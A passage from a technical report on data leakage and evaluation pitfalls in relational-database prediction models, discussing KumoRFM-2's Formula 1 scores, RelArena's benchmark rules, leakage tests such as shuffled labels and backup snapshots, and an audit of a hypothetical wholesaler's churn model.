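The model pretrained only on ordinary artificial databases scores 0.826, yet it hardly matters to it which label belongs to which row. Chen and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a weighted average of the labels in its context:

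ŷ ≈ Σ α(x, xᵢ) yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the label of row i in the context, and the weight α depends on how similar that row is to the query x. If the model has not learned a useful measure of similarity, the weights are nearly equal and the prediction is close to the plain mean of the labels. Shuffling the labels doesn't change this mean, so a customer with the past labels yes, no, no and no has a rate of 25% in any order.

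The shuffling test can therefore miss persistence. A small drop does not prove that the model ignores past labels, since it may be averaging them. Removing the labels would expose that reliance, as it did in the ablation by Ranjan and colleagues.

A large drop in score when columns are shuffled does not show that a model is good. When predicting which users ignore invitations, the model pretrained on real databases without the test tasks lost more from shuffling than the one pretrained on ordinary artificial databases. It also scored lower before shuffling (0.701 against 0.795).

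A separate project also called *OpenRFM*, an independent attempt to reproduce KumoRFM-2, includes both kinds of test. Its evaluation program can zero or shuffle the labels in the context, and it reports the score of a logistic regression that uses only the entity's own row. According to the project's instructions, a large drop in score after changing the labels means the model learns from the context, and a small drop means the score comes mostly from the entity's fixed features. The regression is a useful comparison because it scores between 62 and 70 depending on the task, while the model's average AUROC over 12 tasks is about 69.

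That reading of a large drop is too generous if the context includes the entity's own past labels. Setting all labels to zero would produce a large drop both in a model that learns from other customers and in one that only repeats each customer's record. The wholesaler should therefore remove each customer's own past labels and other customers' labels in separate runs, and score the customers who ordered last winter separately in each run. It should blank the labels rather than set them to zero, because a zero may look like a real "no". For a fine-tuned model, it should also blank the older orders, from which the model could reconstruct the missing labels.

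## Cut-offs, dataset versions and tuning in reported scores

Two teams can test the same model on the same task without leakage and still publish scores ten points apart. The score depends on how recent the model's input is, which version of the data the team downloaded, how many settings it tried and how it averaged its results. Papers often omit these details, so a company comparing published scores may mistake differences in testing for differences between models.

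Hayler and colleagues examined how the developers of nine relational methods had tested them. In August 2026, Hayler's group released RelArena, software that re-runs such methods under the same rules.

### A frozen database or an updated one

Suppose the wholesaler sets its test cut-off at 1 June 2025 and tests a model at three prediction times. It can freeze the database at the cut-off or let the model read everything up to each row's own date.

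| Prediction time | Latest order in the frozen database | Latest order in the updated database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2025 | 31 May | 31 May |
| 1 September 2025 | 31 May | 31 August |
| 1 December 2025 | 31 May | 30 November |

Neither test leaks, because the model never reads an order from after the prediction time. But the December forecast is much harder with the frozen database, where the newest order is six months old. Testing on the frozen database suits a wholesaler that gives a consultant one copy of its records and uses the forecasts for the rest of the year, while testing on the updated database suits one that runs the model every quarter on live records.

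RelBench freezes the database, which also keeps the labels of earlier test rows out of the input for later ones. Its data-loading software enforces the freeze, but developers who write their own loading code can use an updated database instead. Hayler and colleagues found that KumoRFM-2 and the models based on the Relational Transformer use an updated database, and that the first KumoRFM probably did too.

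The choice between an updated and a frozen database makes no difference on six of the seven databases in RelBench's first version, because every test row has the same date as the cut-off. In the Formula 1 database, the test rows span three to six years. A model using the updated database can read a driver's results from the previous race, while one using the frozen database may be missing several seasons of results.

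In *TabPFN-3* (2026), the Prior Labs team re-ran KumoRFM-2 with the frozen database. The table compares its results with those that Kumo AI published.

| Formula 1 task | Published, updated database | Re-run, frozen database |
|---|---|---|
| Driver fails to finish (AUROC) | 84.59 | 72.03 |
| Driver qualifies in the top three (AUROC) | 92.18 | 82.09 |
| Finishing position (MAE, lower is better) | 2.854 | 4.022 |

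Prior Labs sells a competing model, but weak settings do not seem to explain the drop. It used Kumo's scripts with the largest context they allow, which did slightly better than the default. On five tasks from the Amazon, H&M and Stack Exchange databases, where both tests use the same data, the re-run scores were only 0.7 to 2.0 points below the published ones. The frozen database therefore probably explains most of the 12.6- and 10.1-point drops on the two yes-or-no tasks.

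This is enough to change a ranking. KumoRFM-2's published average over RelBench's 12 yes-or-no tasks is 79.6, ahead of the graph network RelGNN at 78.1. Replacing only its two Formula 1 scores with the re-run ones lowers the average to 77.7, below RelGNN. Kumo AI presents KumoRFM-2 as the first few-shot foundation model to beat task-specific models on common benchmarks. On these 12 tasks, that result depends on which database is used for the two Formula 1 tasks.

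The updated database may also explain the strong Formula 1 scores of general language models, which Kumo AI attributes to memorised results. Gemma3-27B, which scored 91.4 on the top-three task, received the same information as the Relational Transformer. It could have done well by using each driver's recent results, whether or not it had memorised any races.

### The score of 99.6

In May 2025, Kumo's developers reported an AUROC of 99.62 on the top-three task for a fine-tuned version of the first KumoRFM. That score means the ranking was almost perfect, although crashes and engine failures are common in the sport.

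*No Need to Train Your RDB Foundation Model*, the RDBLearn paper, argued that the score might indicate a leak in the Formula 1 data, since nobody should be able to forecast such uncertain events so well. Its comparison left out the Formula 1 database and the event database that had a known leak. In May 2026, the Prior Labs team suggested that the first KumoRFM's strong results, especially on Formula 1, were partly due to a different test. Hayler and colleagues then explained in detail how the frozen and updated databases differ.

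The updated database is the most likely reason for most of the high Formula 1 scores, but it does not fully explain the score of 99.62. On RelBench's public leaderboard, other models that use the updated database score between 82.6 and 92.2 on the same task. Fine-tuning raised the first KumoRFM's score by more than eight points on the top-three task, but by only 0.2 points on predicting who fails to finish. The fine-tuned model also scored 78.3 on an Avito task about user visits, nearly nine points above the next best method, although the Avito database is the same in both versions. None of these papers re-ran the fine-tuned model, so a leak or some other fault remains possible.

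Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the same scores. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues still omitted the Formula 1 database, citing potential leakage mentioned in earlier work. *Towards Foundation Models for Relational Databases with Language Models and Graph* (2026) instead treats KumoRFM's scores of 82.41 and 82.63 on the did-not-finish prediction task as an upper bound for its own model, which scored 67.40. The newer KumoRFM-2 scored only 72.03 on the frozen database, so the real gap is probably much smaller.

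The leaderboard lists scores from frozen and updated databases side by side and does not help readers tell them apart. Its "regime" column shows only whether developers trained a model for the task.

### Rows at the cut-off and new versions of the data

Whether a model may read rows stamped exactly at the prediction time is an open question that also affects comparisons. It arises on the six databases where freezing makes no difference, because their test rows share the cut-off date, so it could affect more tasks than the Formula 1 problem does.

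Hayler and colleagues have not measured the effect. RelArena currently permits both practices, which may disadvantage flattening methods, including Prior Labs' own, because they do not read such rows. Until its developers settle on one rule, small differences between the two groups of methods are hard to interpret.

Published scores can also come from different versions of the data. The February 2026 update that corrected the event labels also regenerated the Stack Exchange database. A paper that copies an older score and sets it beside a new one from the current version is therefore comparing results on different data, even if the task name is the same.

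### Choosing settings by their test scores

If a developer tries many versions of a model and reports the best test score, that score is partly luck. Suppose the wholesaler tries ten equally good versions, each with a true AUROC of 0.70. With 200 lapsing customers among 1,000 in the test set, chance typically moves each score by about 0.02. If the errors were independent, the best of ten would average about 0.73 and the best of 384 about 0.76. The actual bias is smaller because all versions are tested on the same customers, so their errors are correlated. The wholesaler can avoid this bias by choosing a version on the validation rows and using the test rows only once.

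For several leading models, outsiders cannot tell which data the developers used to choose the settings. KumoRFM-2's released configurations vary five settings from task to task, and the values used allow 384 combinations. RelGNN's vary nine settings and allow more than 25,000 combinations. Neither team explained how it had chosen the values, and public requests for an explanation were still open when Hayler and colleagues published their paper. A buyer therefore cannot know how much of the reported performance would carry over to a new database, where nobody has found the right settings yet. This is not evidence that either team used test scores to choose its settings.

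Simon Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* measures how much such choices can add to a score, using 2,047 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and a median of about 1,900 rows. Roth used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the rows at random into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four. For each dataset, Roth ran this procedure once correctly and once with a single deliberate fault, keeping the same split and random seed, and took the difference in AUROC as the effect of the fault. Roth formed hypotheses on half of the datasets and checked them on the other half, where all the testable effects reappeared.

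Roth groups the faults into four classes:

| Class | Example | Average gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | scaling columns using all rows | below 0.005 |
| Selection | choosing among configurations by their test scores | 0.040 |
| Selection | reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |
| Selection | stopping training when the test score peaks | 0.008 |
| Memorisation | copying test rows into the training data | above 0.07 at extreme settings |
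| Boundary | splitting at random where the data change over time | 0.023 |

The two largest selection effects raised the score on 92% of datasets. Picking the best of ten seeds mostly rewards luck, because a seed sets the random choices in training. The gain from picking seeds disappeared by 5,000 rows. Some of the gain from choosing among configurations remained at 100,000 rows, which Roth attributes to real differences between algorithms. Memorisation was strongest in models that can fit individual rows, such as decision trees, and weakest in naive Bayes, a simple method based on averages.

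Test-set size also affects how much seed selection and tuning can change scores on relational benchmarks. RelBench's Amazon task has more than 350,000 test customers, so reporting only the best seed would raise the score little. The task of predicting whether a user will attend another event has only 246 test rows, so undocumented tuning could change its score much more.

Roth also checked the usual 95% interval from five folds, which is the mean score plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of five. These intervals contained the true value only about 55% of the time. Leaving out the division by the square root of five raised this to about 87%. For five scores with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.02, this change widens the interval from 0.80 ± 0.018 to 0.80 ± 0.039. Many differences between models that look reliable in published comparisons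 may therefore be noise.

The study provides much less evidence about leakage in databases, because nearly all its tests split single tables at random. If the data have dates, a random split can put later rows in the training set and earlier ones in the test set. This happens in both the correct and the faulty run, so the leak cancels out when Roth subtracts one score from the other. Roth notes this problem and ran a separate experiment on 129 datasets with time columns, but could verify the timestamps as genuine in only 14. The gain of 0.023 comes from these datasets, and on the benchmarks without real change over time the gain was close to zero.

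The tiny effect of scaling also may not carry over to a database. An average over a table of unrelated rows reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but an average in a database can include orders from the outcome window, as in the earlier example of average order value. Roth's results are good evidence that choosing by test score is a serious fault, but they don't show whether it is worse than a missing date filter or a careless join.

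### Copied baselines and different averages

Researchers often copy the scores of competing methods from earlier papers. Hayler and colleagues admit that Prior Labs did this in its TabPFN-3 report. Copying saves a lot of computing, and it is sometimes the only option because a competitor has not released its code. But any differences in the database, version or tuning then affect the comparison. The RelGNN and RelGT papers compared their own tuned models with the scores of an untuned graph network, so it's unclear how much of the new models' advantage came from better design.

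A copied baseline score can also be wrong because of a software fault. Hayler and colleagues noticed that LightGBM had an AUROC of 50% and a negative R-squared on the autocomplete tasks in RelBench's second version. They found that the software gave LightGBM only missing values at test time, so it could do no better than guess.

The same fault may explain why LightGBM predicted the right plant for only 59.7% of the items in SAP's sales orders. Always predicting the most common plant would probably score about the same. Kumo AI reports that this rule scores 0.59 on a related measure, mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by the right answer's rank. If LightGBM received only blanks for this task, its low score is not evidence that an order's own row is free of target proxies.

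Papers also summarise their results in different ways. For binary classification tasks, most report the unweighted mean of the AUROC scores. For regression tasks, some average the raw errors, even though their units differ. The error in predicting the value of an Amazon product is around 50, so a 1% change in that error is larger than the entire error on each of five other tasks. Other papers first divide each error by that of a reference model, but they use at least four different reference models. Still others use R-squared.

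The choice of average can reverse a ranking without any change in the underlying scores. The table shows two averages of the same nine errors, where lower is better.

| How the average adjusts for units | KumoRFM-2 | RelGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Divides by LightGBM's error (Kumo AI) | 0.822 | 0.861 |
| Divides by the standard deviation of the outcome (RelBench's leaderboard) | 0.291 | 0.285 |

KumoRFM-2 is much better at forecasting H&M sales, while RelGNN is much better at predicting the success of clinical trial sites. H&M sales vary widely, so forecast errors are small compared with the standard deviation of sales. KumoRFM-2's lead there shrinks from 0.26 on the first scale to 0.04 on the second, but its deficit on trial sites hardly changes. Both averages are valid, but the sales tasks are a better guide than either for a company that forecasts sales.

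Some papers also leave out three to six of the 21 tasks, citing suspected leakage or giving no reason. This can favour a method that does badly on the omitted tasks. Readers can correct for this only if the paper reports a score for each task.

### RelArena's rules and first results

RelArena tries to remove these differences. It uses the 21 forecasting tasks from RelBench's first version, 12 with yes-or-no outcomes and nine with numerical ones. Every method receives the same version of the data. RelArena freezes the database at the validation cut-off during tuning and at the test cut-off for the final score. RDBLearn's original tuning did not match the final test in this way, so its choice of settings was less reliable.

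Developers can submit a method to RelArena as a model or as a system. For a model, the developer lists the settings that may vary, and RelArena tries some of them and picks those that perform best on the validation data. This makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the model's design. A system includes its own tuning procedure, so the comparison shows only which complete package predicts best.

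RelArena compares each pair of methods on every task and converts the wins into Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess. A method that always predicts the same value has a rating of 1000, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of the time. These are the first results of Hayler and colleagues:

| Method | Submitted as | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| RT-PluRel (Relational Transformer pretrained on artificial databases) | system | 1861 |
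| TabPFN-Rel, with text columns | model | 1826 |
| TabPFN-Rel, without text columns | model | 1727 |
| GraphSAGE | model | 1655 |
| RelGT | model | 1584 |
| RDBLearn | model | 1554 |
| RelGNN | model | 1519 |
| Constant for each entity | no learning | 1256 |
| Constant for all entities | no learning | 1000 |

The first two are nearly tied. A 35-point lead means RT-PluRel would win about 55% of the time, and the results come from a single random seed. Elo ratings also depend only on which model wins each task, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

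The results for RelGNN need particular caution. On a scale that covers both published and re-run scores, RelGNN fell from 1949 as published to 1503 when re-run, while GraphSAGE rose slightly from 1691 to 1714. RelArena tried at most ten of RelGNN's many possible configurations per task. Prior Labs also had to rewrite the training code, because RelGNN's developers had released only trained models.

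Results on one Stack Exchange task, predicting which users will earn a badge, suggest that something went wrong in the re-runs. RelGNN's AUROC fell from 89.0 to 62.1 and RelGT's from 86.3 to 57.4. Both new scores are well below the 78.9 achieved by predicting a constant for each entity. The new version of the database is unlikely to be the main cause, because GraphSAGE scored 88.9 both times. A buyer should treat RelGNN's place in the table as a result for one implementation with limited tuning, not as proof that its design is poor.

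Hayler and colleagues declare a conflict of interest because Prior Labs released both the benchmark and TabPFN-Rel, which ranks first among the models. In response, they say they used the field's most popular tasks and took their rules from TabArena, an established benchmark for single tables. But two of the project's leaders, Lennart Purucker and Frank Hutter, also helped create TabArena. RT-PluRel comes from Stanford, and its contributor, Rishabh Ranjan, is a co-author of the RelArena paper. According to the paper, neither Ranjan nor the other Stanford adviser, Jure Leskovec, helped design the benchmark.

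The public code is the better safeguard, because competitors can correct how RelArena runs their methods and submit new versions. RelGNN's developers have the most to gain from doing so. KumoRFM-2 is missing from the first results, so RelArena can't yet compare it with the other methods on the same data.

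## Offline tests that expose leakage and shortcuts

Common rules such as RelArena's make scores comparable, but the same leaking column may still raise every method's score. To find such faults, a company has to test its own data and code. Researchers who study why published machine-learning results fail to hold up have developed several tests that can be run on past records before anyone relies on the model. Each test exposes only some faults, and most are designed for a single table, so a company with a relational database has to adapt them.

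### Model info sheets and REFORMS

The procedure that takes the least work is to write down why the model has no leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan designed their model info sheets for this. The modeller answers 21 questions that make up three arguments: the test rows had no influence on training, every input is legitimate, and the test cases come from the population the claim is about. One argument can cover a group of columns, so the wholesaler could write a single justification for everything it calculates from earlier orders.

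*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a broader checklist that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on. Its 32 items run from a study's goals to its limitations, and three of them concern leakage. These require researchers to show that pre-processing and modelling used only training data, explain how they handled duplicates and related rows, and justify each input.

The best argument for checklists is that no software can decide whether a column is a legitimate input. Epic, an American health software company, released a sepsis-prediction model to hospitals across the country that used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. Doctors typically prescribe antibiotics for sepsis after they diagnose it, so someone who had to justify that input in writing would probably have noticed the leak. There is also evidence that checklists change behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues report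 that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, came with code and data in 2018, and over 75% did after the conference introduced a checklist in 2019. This increase shows better reporting but does not show that the papers had fewer errors.

The main objection to a checklist is that the claims it records can be wrong. An analyst who believes that clerks enter the closure reason before a customer leaves will write that the column is legitimate, and others may then trust the completed form. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this problem and add that nobody can verify an info sheet without the code and data. They found that their sheet would have detected every error in four flawed studies, but they already knew what the errors were. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, argues that documentation cannot prevent this kind of failure,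 and cites fields where leaked results spread despite reporting checklists. However, Roth does not show that the researchers in those fields had used the checklists, and distributes software meant to prevent such failures.

REFORMS excludes commercial prediction. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a company can often easily see whether its predictions come true, which is a better test than a checklist. This argument is less convincing for the wholesaler, which should not need 90 days to discover that it gave the model the closure reason. Filling in a sheet takes an afternoon, so it makes sense as a first step, but not as the only one.

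### Re-running the code, and the civil-war studies

In an independent review, someone outside the project runs its code on its data to check whether they get the published score. The reviewer learns little about leakage from this check alone, because leaky code reproduces the same inflated score. But they now have a working copy, so they can correct one suspected error at a time and measure how the score changes.

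Kapoor and Narayanan did this for research on predicting civil wars. They found 124 papers, 12 of which predicted civil war, tested models on separate data and came with complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these four were the only ones that claimed complex models such as random forests beat logistic regression.

After the errors were corrected, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the studies, and in the fourth their lead in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Even then the comparison favored the complex models, because political scientists had designed the logistic regression models to explain past wars rather than forecast new ones. The errors had also inflated the simple models' results, but Kapoor and Narayanan found that the complex models fitted the spurious patterns more easily.

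The effect may be so large because the missing values were guessed using the outcome column, which writes the label into the inputs. The fault in three of the studies was a dataset in which someone had filled the gaps in training and test rows together, but filling gaps with medians of all rows made no measurable difference in Sharma's benchmark. The wholesaler should therefore ask how its software fills gaps as well as which rows it uses.

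The re-analysis also found that nine of the 12 papers gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One paper had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data. Its model's AUROC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model's lead over four simpler ones was not statistically significant.

Four in 12 does not estimate the rate across the field, because the re-analysis covered only papers that shared complete code and data. Review is also time-consuming. Kapoor and colleagues describe two editors who spent 13 months trying to re-run the code behind 12 papers in a special issue and succeeded with seven. A company checking its own project has the data, software and analyst in-house, so the check should take days or weeks.

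### Shuffled labels and nested validation

Another test destroys the relationship between inputs and outcome on purpose, and then checks that the model fails:

1. Shuffle the labels among the customers at each prediction time, before any step that uses them.
2. Run the entire pipeline, including the encoding of categories, the choice of columns, tuning, training and scoring.
3. Repeat this about 20 times and average the AUROC.

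Since the labels are now random, the average should be 0.5. With 200 lapsed customers among 1,000, a single run can vary by chance between about 0.455 and 0.545, but the average of 20 runs should stay within about 0.01 of 0.5. A higher average means test labels reached the model through the pipeline, for example through a departure rate per manager calculated over all rows, columns chosen before the split, or copies of a customer's row in both the training and test sets.

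A score of 0.5 on shuffled labels does not rule out target proxies. Proxies such as the closure reason and the account status are stored in the database and do not change when the analyst shuffles the labels. Shuffling therefore breaks their link with the outcome, so a model that uses them scores 0.5, just as a model without them does.

Testing on random labels also shows how much tuning can inflate a score. Roth describes an experiment by Varma and Simon (2006), who gave 40 cases random labels, so that the true error rate of any model was 50%. When they chose the model's settings by cross-validation, the error measured on the same folds was between 38% and 42%.

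Nested validation removes most of this bias by choosing the settings in an inner loop and scoring the result in an outer loop, on rows that the inner loop never used. In the same experiment, it cut the bias to at most four percentage points. It needs more training runs. Trying 20 settings on five folds takes 100 runs, and nesting that inside five outer folds takes 505, including the five final models. The wholesaler would arrange the loops by date, choosing settings on the rows of 1 December and scoring on those of 1 March. Nested validation does not expose a leaking column, because the column is present in both loops.

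### Sealed test sets and a decade of Kaggle leaks

With a sealed test set, someone other than the modeller keeps the test labels and scores the finished model once, so nobody can choose settings by their test score. Kaggle runs its prediction contests this way. But in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than ten years of competitions and found that whoever prepares the sealed data can build a leak into it.

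| Competition | How the answer leaked |
|---|---|
| Detecting artificial signals in radio telescope data | The organisers processed the files class by class and did not reset the file times. |
| The same competition | The artificial signals had a lower numerical precision than the background, which slightly shifted their averages. |
| Detecting fraudulent ad clicks | Among events with the same timestamp, the positive cases came after the negative ones. |
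| Predicting how long AI models take to run | The organisers shuffled two subsets with the same random seed, so the order of one helped with the other. |
| Predicting laboratory earthquakes | A research paper had already described the test data, with a graph. |

None of these leaks is in a column that an info sheet would list. A company's database has similar traces, such as the order of rows in an export, the time of the last backup or the number of decimal places in amounts from an old system. The wholesaler can check for them by training a small model on only row position, file times and number formats. If that model beats chance, the wholesaler should find out why.

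The paper recommends treating competitions as the gold standard, but this deserves some caution because most of its authors work at Kaggle. It gives examples of leaks but doesn't report how many competitions had them. The examples are credible, since they don't make Kaggle look good.

Sculley and colleagues' strongest remedy is to test on data that does not exist yet. In a 2023 contest, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later on newly published results. The organisers of another contest freeze the submitted programs for three months, then test them on software problems reported in the meantime. The wholesaler could store its predictions on 1 August 2026 and score them on 30 October. Orders that nobody has placed cannot leak through future records, target proxies or pretraining data. The drawbacks are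 that the wholesaler must wait for the results and cannot tell from a bad score which fault caused it.

### Registration and the reusable holdout

A company that wants to commit to a plan before it sees any results can use the two-part form proposed in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023). Before training, the modeller records the question, outcome, inputs, data split, measure of success and baselines. After tuning but before the test, the modeller adds the final model and its settings, any changes to the plan, and whether anyone has already looked at the test data.

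Registration guards against choosing whichever question gives the best number, a fault that involves no leakage. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how widely a social media post will spread. A model that predicts whether a post gets at least 10 re-posts can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts do. A model that predicts the number of re-posts from the same data has an R-squared of about 35%. The wholesaler could likewise choose between a 60-day and a 90-day window, or between accuracy and AUROC, based on which gives the better result. Registration does not by itself prevent leakage, because the registered plan can still include the closure reason as an input.

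Six doctoral students tried the form, with 90 minutes to predict teenage depression from a survey. They first received training data with the outcome columns shuffled, so that they could study each column without seeing which ones predicted the outcome. Companies could do the same. When asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three students said they would stick to the plan, and the other three described going back to the test data, which the form was designed to prevent. The trial was tiny and had no comparison group, but it suggests that a plan works better if someone else holds the test labels.

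A sealed set can be used for only one test, which is wasteful if data are scarce. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, with a procedure called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a model, and the software compares its accuracy on the training data and the holdout set. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the software returns the holdout figure with some random noise and counts the query toward a fixed limit. Otherwise, it returns only the training figure. With a threshold of two points, the software returns 81% for a model with 81% on training data and 80% on the holdout. For a model with 95% and 78%, it returns a figure near 78%, and the analyst learns that the model has overfitted.

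This limits how much the analyst can learn about individual holdout rows. With only 1,000 customers, the wholesaler could probably ask only a few questions before the noise made the answers useless or the budget ran out. The method also would not detect a target proxy, because the proxy would produce 95% on both sets.

### Tests for linked tables

The following tests extend these ideas to databases. They are based on how the leaks work rather than on published trials, so there are no figures for how many faults they find.

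**Rebuilding from a snapshot.** The wholesaler restores its backup from the night of 28 February in a separate system. It runs the same feature code, with a prediction time of 1 March, on the backup and on the July database, and compares the resulting inputs cell by cell. Any difference comes from something that staff or software wrote after the prediction time. Some differences are harmless, such as a corrected postcode, so the wholesaler should also compare the scores. The training rows dated 1 December need a backup from 30 November. If only the test rows come from a backup, the score measures how a model trained on leaky data would do in live use.

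This test exposes missing date filters, overwritten fields, backdated records and most target proxies at once. It does not expose faults in label handling, such as a departure rate that includes test customers, because both runs take their labels from the task table. Restoring old backups may take days, and many companies do not keep them for long.

**Randomising future records.** An easier version of the test needs no backup. The analyst saves the labels, copies the July database, randomises all orders and tickets dated 1 March or later, and runs the feature code again. The inputs for 1 March should not change. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar check when they added later labels to their data. The test finds missing filters and summaries that include records from after the prediction time. It misses overwritten fields such as account status, because the copy keeps their current values.

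**Planting a column.** The analyst adds information that nobody could have had on 1 March, such as the number of orders in the following 90 days, and checks whether the pipeline lets it through. It is worth planting this information in three places: a linked row dated 30 May, an undated column of the customers table, and an undated column of the account managers table. A pipeline with a working date filter rejects the dated row but usually accepts the undated columns. A person therefore has to check the real undated columns, although the test does not show that they leak.

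**Rolling the cut-off forward.** In July the wholesaler has closed outcome windows for 4 June, 2 September, 1 December and 1 March, so it can run three tests, each on a later date than its training rows. Large swings between the scores suggest that performance depends on the season. Comparing these scores with those from a random split shows how much the random split inflates performance, but early rounds also score lower because they have fewer training rows. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* controls for this by repeating the test with randomly ordered rows and equally small training sets. On 92 sets of currency prices, where the past should not help, the control and the dated test agreed to within 0.006. On credit card fraud, the dated test scored 0.12 lower on a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 lower on all 284,000. Rolling the cut-off does not expose target proxies, because they are present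 at every date.

**Removing one table or path at a time.** The analyst retrains the model without the tickets table, then without the account managers table, and so on. If the model follows keys, the analyst can also block a single path, such as the one from a customer to the account manager and on to that manager's other customers. Testing each table takes one training run, or one prediction run for an in-context model. As with single columns, a large drop in the score is a reason to investigate but does not prove a leak, and a small drop does not rule one out.

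**Splitting by entity**, so that the test customers are absent from the training data, exposes a model's reliance on memorised customers and shared owners. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* includes one such test, on ad clicks, where a random split gave an AUROC only 0.01 higher than a split by advertisement. The paper predicts larger effects for patients and customers but could not measure them because most public datasets have lost their identifier columns.

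### Software that blocks errors in advance

Some static analysis tools look for leakage in code without running it. Roth describes one by Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban that labels each variable in a notebook as training data, test data or a mixture, and follows it from line to line. It warns when test data enter a training step. On 2,111 notebooks from Kaggle, 93% of its warnings were correct, but that figure doesn't measure how many leaks it missed. Such tools need almost no resources to run, but they read analysis code, so they would probably not catch a missing date condition inside a database query.

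Roth's own software goes further and refuses to carry out certain steps. It has eight operations, and the important distinction is between "evaluate", which scores a model on validation rows as often as the analyst likes, and "assess", which scores it on test rows once. The software fingerprints each part of the data when it makes the split. It then enforces four rules:

- Nobody can assess the same test set twice.
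- Pre-processing must come after the split.
- Each operation accepts only the kind of data meant for it, so test rows cannot enter training.
- Training accepts no data that did not pass through the split.

Roth acknowledges the software's limits. Restarting the program erases its record of which test sets have been used, and splitting the same data again with another seed produces a fresh test set. Most important for databases, the software cannot detect a leaking column that existed before the split. An analyst who flattens the wholesaler's database does nearly all the risky work in queries before that point, so the software would not flag the closure reason, the current account status or an average over future orders. It mainly protects against choosing models by their test scores. Roth proposes an experiment with students to test whether people who use the software make fewer errors, but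 has not yet run it.

### An audit of the wholesaler's model

In a hypothetical example, a consultant delivers a model to a wholesaler in July. The model scores an AUROC of 0.96 on the task rows of 1 March, while a rule that repeats each customer's last known label scores 0.83. The wholesaler starts with the tests that take the least effort and repairs each fault before moving on.

| Test | Effort | Finding | AUROC after repair |
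|---|---|---|---|
| Info sheet for the customers table | an afternoon | The closure reason and the date of the final invoice are inputs. | 0.93 |
| Planted columns | an afternoon | The pipeline rejects late rows but accepts undated columns. | 0.93 |
| Changing the future | a day | The average order value includes later orders. | 0.92 |
| Shuffled labels, 20 runs | a day, mostly computing | The average is 0.56, because the departure rate per delivery address includes test customers. | 0.90 |
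| Three cut-off dates | two days | Scores are similar at all three. | 0.90 |
| Removing one table at a time | three days | The account managers table has a column for accounts lost this year. | 0.87 |
| Backups of 30 November and 28 February | a week | The account status has changed since, and some tickets are backdated. | 0.85 |
| Re-run by an outside reviewer | two weeks | The reviewer gets the same score and finds nothing new. | 0.85 |
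| Predictions of 1 August, scored on 30 October | 90 days | The score holds up. | 0.84 |

The model's lead over the simple rule shrinks from 0.13 to 0.02 in July, much as the lead of the complex civil-war models did. The remaining 0.85 may come mostly from persistence, so the wholesaler should now score the customers who ordered last winter separately. This takes minutes, but the result would have been misleading earlier because the closure reason identifies lapsing customers in every group.

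The best order for these tests depends on what a company already has. A company that can restore a backup in an hour should start with the backups, because they alone would have exposed every fault in the table except the departure rate per address.

The next table lists the main faults with the tests that expose them and the tests that they usually survive.

| Fault | Exposed by | Usually missed by |
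|---|---|---|
| Missing date filter or late-running summary | changing the future, snapshot | shuffled labels, nested validation |
| Overwritten field or backdated record | snapshot, predictions scored later | changing the future, shuffled labels |
| Target proxy | info sheet, snapshot, predictions scored later | shuffled labels, sealed test set, rolling cut-off |
| Rows copied by a join | counting rows, shuffled labels, split by entity | snapshot |
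| Outcome averages that include test labels | shuffled labels | snapshot, planted column |
| Related customers on both sides of a split | split by entity, split by date | shuffled labels, snapshot |
| Columns that only the support set has | comparing columns and fill rates with live queries | any test in which the queries have them too |
| Test data in the pretraining corpus | predictions scored later | snapshot, shuffled labels |
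| Settings chosen by test score | sealed test set, nested validation | snapshot, planted column |
| Shortcut such as persistence | scoring groups separately, removing past labels | snapshot, sealed test set, predictions scored later |

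## Whether a deployed system does what its owners intend

After its audit, the wholesaler has a model with an AUROC of about 0.85 and no known leaks. The AUROC measures how well the model ranks customers by whether they will order within 90 days. The wholesaler bought the model to keep customers, and whether it does so also depends on which outcome the company recorded, when the warnings arrive, what happens when staff act on them, and how many customers staff can call. The company can answer some of these questions from past records. For the rest, it has to run the model on live data or do an experiment.

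### Recorded outcomes and goals

A well-known mismatch between the outcome a program predicts and the goal it serves involves a commercial program that US hospitals used to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The program predicted each patient's health costs from the previous year's insurance claims, so it used no future data. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

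The hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients, but the system forecast costs. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers link this gap to barriers to care and lower trust in doctors, among other causes. An accurate forecast of costs therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

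The researchers then trained three models on the same inputs, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
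| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

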